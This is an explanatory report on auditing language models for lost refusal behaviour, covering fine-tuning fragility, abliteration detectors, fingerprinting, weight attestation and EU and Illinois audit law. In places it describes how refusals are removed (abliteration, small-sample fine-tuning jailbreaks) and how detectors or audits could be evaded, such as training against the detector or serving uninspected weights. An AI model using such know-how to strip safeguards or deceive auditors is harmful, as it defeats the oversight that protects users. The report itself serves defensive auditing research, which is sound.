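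### When does fragility matter?

Fragility matters most when people other than the developer can change the model. Anyone can edit an open-weight model, and a filter in the developer's app doesn't protect the copies that others download. The same applies if someone leaks a proprietary model's weights. A high refusal rate before release is weak evidence of how modified versions will behave.

Hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a provider's model without receiving its weights, creates a similar risk. Che and colleagues cite earlier work that jailbroke GPT-3.5 with ten training examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this result comes from one setting and may not apply to other models. Customers can also weaken refusal by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies how safety can collapse after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content.

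An auditor can use hosted fine-tuning to measure a model's fragility without seeing its weights. With the provider's permission, the auditor could train the model on a few harmful examples at a time and test its refusals after each round, much as Jiang and colleagues did. If the provider screens training data, the result would also reflect that screening, which is useful for judging the service but makes it harder to isolate the model's own fragility.

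Fragility matters less when one provider holds the weights and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. Customers then can't alter its weights or activations, so their main concern is how it responds to prompts, including jailbreaks. The provider could still weaken refusal through a later update, but an auditor who repeats the test with 20 harmful prompts after the update is deployed would notice a broad loss.

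## What does access to weights or activations add?

An auditor with a model's weights can see whether and how someone has changed them, and whether the model still reacts internally to harmful requests as the original does. In a test on 94 public checkpoints, this evidence distinguished fairly well between models that had lost their refusals and models with harmless edits. Auditors still need output tests, because the provider may serve different weights from the ones inspected, and because filters and system prompts also affect the answers people receive.

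### An audit with two internal signals

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) presents an audit for platforms that host models for download. The platform needs the uploaded checkpoint, called the candidate, and a reference model, which is the original or a close relative. The audit calculates two numbers.

The first is the activation gap. Using the reference model alone, the auditor computes a refusal direction for each layer in roughly the middle third of the network. The prompts come in 500 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic that begins with the same verb, so that differences in wording matter less. The auditor then runs both models and measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie, on average, along the reference's directions:

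ρ = separation in the candidate / separation in the reference

If the two kinds of prompt lie 8 units apart in the reference and 2 units apart in the candidate, ρ is 0.25. An intact candidate should score near 1, and the score falls towards 0 as refusal disappears. Dividing by the reference's separation makes scores comparable between model families whose activations differ in scale.

The second number is the weight signal. The auditor subtracts the candidate's weights from the reference's, one matrix at a time, for the matrices in the same layers that write to the residual stream. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces, and its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are the sizes of those pieces from largest to smallest. The weight signal is the largest piece's share of the total squared size:

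E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, E is 9/11, or 0.82. Ordinary abliteration changes each matrix by rrᵀW, which has rank one and therefore only one nonzero singular value, so E is 1. An edit that changes a matrix in many independent directions gives a lower E. The audit averages E over all the matrices it compares.

To combine the two numbers, the auditor measures how unusual each one is within a comparison group of models. Suppose the group has an average activation gap of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an average weight signal of 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A candidate with an activation gap of ρ = 0.25 and a weight signal of E = 0.82 is two standard deviations below the first average and two above the second, so its score is 2 + 2 = 4. The auditor flags any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. Hurtado used the threshold that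 maximised the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

### How well did it work?

Hurtado compiled a registry of 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. To score a checkpoint, Hurtado had to download all its weights, generate answers to harmful prompts and compute both signals on one workstation. Only 71 checkpoints completed this process. Of these, 57 had lost their refusals, and Hurtado excluded the 14 that still refused. The comparison group was 37 other checkpoints with benign edits, including 26 fine-tuned models and 9 merges, which combine the weights of several models.

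The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95. With a threshold chosen on the same 94 checkpoints, it caught 53 of the 57 altered models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 benign ones. A platform will also have to check models from families that weren't used to set the threshold, so Hurtado repeated the calibration with one family left out each time and tested the threshold on that family. The table gives those results alongside the AUROC for all 94 checkpoints. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered models detected and the share of benign models not flagged.

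| Signal | AUROC | Altered models detected (family left out) | Benign edits flagged (family left out) | Balanced accuracy (family left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 89% |
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 78% |
| Weight signal | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 81% |

The false positive rate was 11%, but it was measured on only 37 benign edits and could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The combined score's AUROC was 0.04 higher than the weight signal's (uncertainty range 0.005 to 0.09), so the activation gap may add little. Hurtado says limited computing time, not the results, determined which checkpoints the study included, but the others in the registry could still behave differently.

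A false positive rate of 11% is high for a platform with many uploads. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 uploaded models have had their refusal behaviour removed. The audit would flag about 18 of them along with about 108 benign uploads, so only one flag in seven would be correct. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged uploads manually instead of rejecting them automatically.

### Why combine the signals?

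The activation gap measures separation along one direction per layer, so it can miss an edit that removes refusal along several directions at once. It can also miss removal in reasoning models, where refusal may depend on the chain of thought written after the audit reads the activations. Hurtado found that both kinds of edit still left a concentrated difference in the weights, which the second signal detected. The combined score missed four altered models, all of them ordinary abliterations.

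The weight signal responds to any concentrated edit, whether or not the edit affects refusal. Hurtado trained an abliterated model on extended refusals, using the method of Abu Shairah and colleagues. The model then refused every harmful prompt in the test, but its weight signal was still 1.0. Hurtado also deleted a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction in another experiment. The weight signal was again 1.0, although the model still refused and its activation gap was 0.99. An auditor who relied on the weight signal alone would have flagged both models. When Hurtado deleted the refusal direction itself, the activation gap fell to about 0 and 75% of the model's answers were unsafe.

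Hurtado concludes that the activation gap avoids false alarms while the weight signal catches more removals. This was true with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for each signal, where the gap caught 63% of the altered models and flagged 14% of the benign ones, and the weight signal caught 90% and flagged 22%. But the table shows the reverse pattern when the thresholds came from other families. The signals do miss different models, although which one flags fewer models overall depends on where the auditor sets the thresholds.

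Hurtado also tried a more direct test, which measures how much less the candidate's weights can write along the refusal direction, or a few related directions, than the reference's weights can. A complete ablation gives a reduction of 100%. This test doesn't need a comparison group, but its balanced accuracy on left-out families was only 82%.

### What can the two signals establish?

Hurtado argues that judges of a model's answers can't establish whether a checkpoint has lost its refusals, because they assess the answers and not the model. Yet the study's labels came from such a judge, Qwen3Guard, which decided whether each checkpoint's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. A second judge from another developer agreed with it on 55 of 59 checkpoints. Because the labels came from an output test, the internal signals could at best match that test in this experiment. A platform that holds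 the weights can also run the model, so it could send the model 20 harmful prompts instead.

The internal signals are more useful for finding out why a model rarely refuses. An unedited copy of a model that never refused much will match its reference on both signals. A low activation gap shows that the candidate has lost a separation that the reference has. A high weight signal shows that someone made a concentrated edit, though not necessarily by ablation. In six Qwen models given ordinary fine-tuning, the weight signal stayed high even as the models stopped refusing.

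Other edits can also cause false positives. The audit wrongly flagged 2 of the 9 merges and 3 of the 26 benign fine-tunes. The benign group contained no models with strengthened refusals, which produce a high weight signal, so Hurtado considers the measured false positive rate optimistic. The group also contained no quantized models, although quantization is one of the most common changes people make before sharing a model.

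Both signals also depend on the reference. Using the wrong version of the original by mistake may do little harm. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the version from before chat training, the weight signal fell only from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough for detection. But if the reference has also lost its refusals, the comparison can't reveal that the candidate has lost them. Hurtado therefore advises platforms to get the reference from its publisher, never from the person who uploads the candidate. Even with a sound reference, an owner can defeat the detector by training a checkpoint against it.

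### Scans of activations alone

A platform could save some work by looking only at activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that measures how many standard deviations separate a model's activations on harmful and harmless content. The simpler version flags a model if this separation is too small, without needing a trusted original to compare against. A second version uses a trusted original to check whether the direction of the separation matches as well.

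Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models, including chat models, base models, abliterated models and models that others had fine-tuned not to refuse. The scanner classified 10 correctly. Models with greater separation tended to comply less often with 20 harmful prompts, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.546, so separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was −0.423, which could easily arise by chance with 14 models.

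The edits left different traces. In the table, a cosine similarity of 1 means the edited model's direction is the same as the original's, and 0 means the two are perpendicular.

| Model | Separation (standard deviations) | Similarity of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base models and some fine-tuned models | 0.5–1.4 | Not given |
| Abliterated Llama 3.1 | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 0.84 |
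| DarkIdol 1.2 Uncensored (fine-tuned) | 5.45 | Preserved |

The simpler version detects the first two kinds of change. The Gemma model can be detected only by comparing it with its original, and neither version detects DarkIdol, which complied with 97% of the harmful prompts. DarkIdol evidently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refuses them. An auditor who sent it 20 harmful prompts would have noticed this at once. The measurements are also noisy, with a typical uncertainty range 3.4 standard deviations wide, which is more than the difference between DarkIdol and the abliterated Llama.

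Hurtado ran both versions of Messenger's scanner on the larger collection of checkpoints. The version without a reference detected 35% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 6% of the benign ones. The version with a reference detected 42% and wrongly flagged 20%. Hurtado's own activation gap detected 83%, and Hurtado attributes the improvement to the way it uses the reference. But it also flagged 27% of the benign models, so part of the higher detection rate came from a looser threshold. The activation gap still had a higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, at 0.84 compared with 0.66 for the scanner with a reference.

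### Identifying which family a model comes from

An auditor can compare a model with its original only if they know which model the original is. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the refusal direction to identify it. They compute the direction at each of the middle layers, average the results and scale the average to length one to get the model's fingerprint. The cosine similarity of two fingerprints indicates whether the models are related.

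The researchers matched each of 76 modified models, derived from six families, to the family with the most similar fingerprint. All 76 matches were correct. The table shows how similar different kinds of modified model were to their originals.

| Change | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.80–0.96 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging with other models | 0.67–0.79 |
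| Removal of safety behaviour (two models) | About 0.5 |
| None (independently trained model) | Close to 0 |

Xu and Sheng suggest that a fall in similarity to about 0.5 could be evidence that someone has tampered with a model's safety behaviour. Two altered models are too few to establish this, and other changes can lower the similarity just as much. Among the modified Llama 3.1 models they compared, one trained to imitate a larger model had a similarity of 0.57 to a quantized copy of the original, and a pruned model, with many weights deleted, had a similarity of 0.30.

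The fingerprint is better suited to checking whether an uploaded model comes from the family its uploader names. A platform could do this first, then obtain the original from its publisher and run a two-signal audit. A family match doesn't show whether the supposed original still refuses, so the platform would still need a trusted source for the reference model. Computing Xu and Sheng's fingerprint also requires the model's weights, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have.

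### How much access does a good audit need?

Researchers disagree about how much auditors can achieve without internal access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only test outputs can't rule out failures on untested prompts or examine the filters separately from the model. They also argue that a developer who knows the test prompts can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

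They argue that an auditor with internal access can search for failures more efficiently, by using the model's calculations to find which change to a prompt would have the most effect. The auditor can also alter activations or fine-tune the model to look for behaviour that normal use doesn't reveal, such as the hidden fragility described in the previous section.

Internal evidence can sometimes also support a broader conclusion. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently. Evidence that a model distinguishes harmful requests internally is less reassuring, because the model may still comply with them, as DarkIdol does. Similarly, the probe that Jiang and colleagues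 trained to recognise refusals worked almost perfectly on models that were close to losing their refusal behaviour.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information from outside the model, including documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. For an audit of refusals, the developer could provide records such as the model's normal refusal rate and a list of deployed checkpoints, which customers often lack.

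Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. A two-signal audit would suit either arrangement because the auditor needs to take away only a few numbers, though someone would have to check that the audit used the right reference.

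Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They compare four things a developer might reveal: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model. The first three aren't enough to determine how a system behaves, because the same data, procedure and design can produce models that behave differently. Querying the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people will use. It also doesn't expose trade secrets, and the same test works on models with different designs.

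Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the provider answers auditors the same way it answers customers. But Cen and Alur don't claim that black-box access is always enough, and Casper and colleagues don't want auditors to stop testing outputs, so the two positions are closer than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests.

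An audit of refusals may need access to both the weights and the outputs. An auditor who inspected only the weights would miss a jailbreak in the system prompt, and one who tested only outputs could miss an abliterated model behind a good filter.

How much access an auditor gets may also depend on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. If the auditor presumes that the provider complies, a lack of evidence favours the provider, who then has little reason to reveal anything. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the provider benefits from supplying evidence. A regulator that wanted to inspect weights could therefore require providers to show that their models still refuse harmful requests, so that the regulator doesn't have to show that they no longer do.

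### Are the inspected weights the ones in use?

Inspecting weights covers only the file inspected. A hosted service may run a different file because of an update, a mistake or deception, so the auditor needs a way to check that the service runs the one they inspected.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different code. If a developer publishes a digitally signed hash, anyone who downloads the model can recompute it to check whether the file is the developer's original. Hurtado recommends signed hashes as a way to obtain a trustworthy reference. A mismatch does not by itself show that the model was abliterated, because converting the weights to a lower precision also changes the hash.

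A hash can't show which file a server has loaded. The trusted hardware described earlier can provide that link in three steps:

1. The auditor inspects a set of weights and records their hash.
2. The provider loads the model into the protected hardware, which measures the software and weights it has loaded and signs the result.
3. The auditor or a customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the recorded hash.

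Cai and colleagues point out that this works only if outsiders can verify the measurements, which requires open-source serving software and a reliable way to distribute the hashes of models. They measured the slowdown on a single Nvidia H100 processor running Llama 3 8B. With one request at a time, protection reduced output by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. Under heavy load, the reduction was less than 3%. Protection also delayed the first token by 6 to 11 milliseconds, which users wouldn't notice. These figures may not apply to the largest models, which need many processors.

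Attestation certifies which weights a service is running, but not whether the model refuses anything. A provider could truthfully certify that it serves an abliterated model. Attestation is useful because an auditor who has inspected a set of weights can use it to confirm that the live service runs those same weights. It would also have to cover the system prompt and filters before the auditor could draw conclusions about the whole system, and output tests would still be the simplest way to check how the parts work together.

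A provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. Cai and colleagues say that such proofs are still very slow for large models. Xu and Sheng propose a narrower use, in which the owner of a private model proves only that a published fingerprint came from the model's weights, but they haven't built the system.

If the provider offers none of these, the auditor can run the inspected weights on another machine and compare the outputs with those of the live service, using the change tests described earlier. This gives weaker evidence that the service runs the inspected weights. Cai and colleagues found that even in a controlled setting, token probabilities from the same model varied with the software and the processor, so the auditor has to allow for small differences. An edit that changes ordinary answers by less than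 this allowance could go unnoticed.

### What access does the law provide?

The European Commission now has the broadest powers. Detailed rules for its evaluations of general-purpose models took effect on 10 August 2026 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The final text keeps the access to weights and hosting infrastructure that earlier drafts proposed. The Commission may also request permission to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running. Its access can extend to everything the provider's employees can access.

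These powers cover nearly everything an audit of refusals might need. With the weights, the Commission's experts could compute both of Hurtado's signals if they had a reference. Permission to modify the system's state would probably let them delete the refusal direction and see how easily the model loses its refusals. They could also check from the hosting infrastructure which weights the provider actually serves. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off any logging that could track its access, which would make it harder for the provider to recognise the audit and treat it differently.

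Article 92 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission use these powers for only two purposes. It can assess whether a provider meets its obligations when the information already requested is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks from models that the Act classifies as posing them, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission must give reasons and a deadline for each request, and a provider that refuses access faces a fine. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question that output tests could answer may not justify a demand for weights.

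The article applies to the provider of the general-purpose model. It's less clear how much it would help against a company that only hosts an abliterated copy of someone else's model.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

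The Illinois audit concerns the developer's conduct more than the model's behaviour. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and reviews its internal controls. The law's main obligations include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and reporting serious incidents. The version of the bill that the state senate passed defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that had stopped refusing requests for phishing emails might therefore fall outside the audit.

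The Illinois bill requires developers to give auditors what is reasonably necessary for the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which summarises the bill before the governor signed it. An auditor could argue that checking a developer's claims about its safeguards requires access to the model's weights, but a developer could reply that documents and test results are enough. The duty applies only to large frontier developers, so a small company that hosts an abliterated open-weight model would not need an audit.
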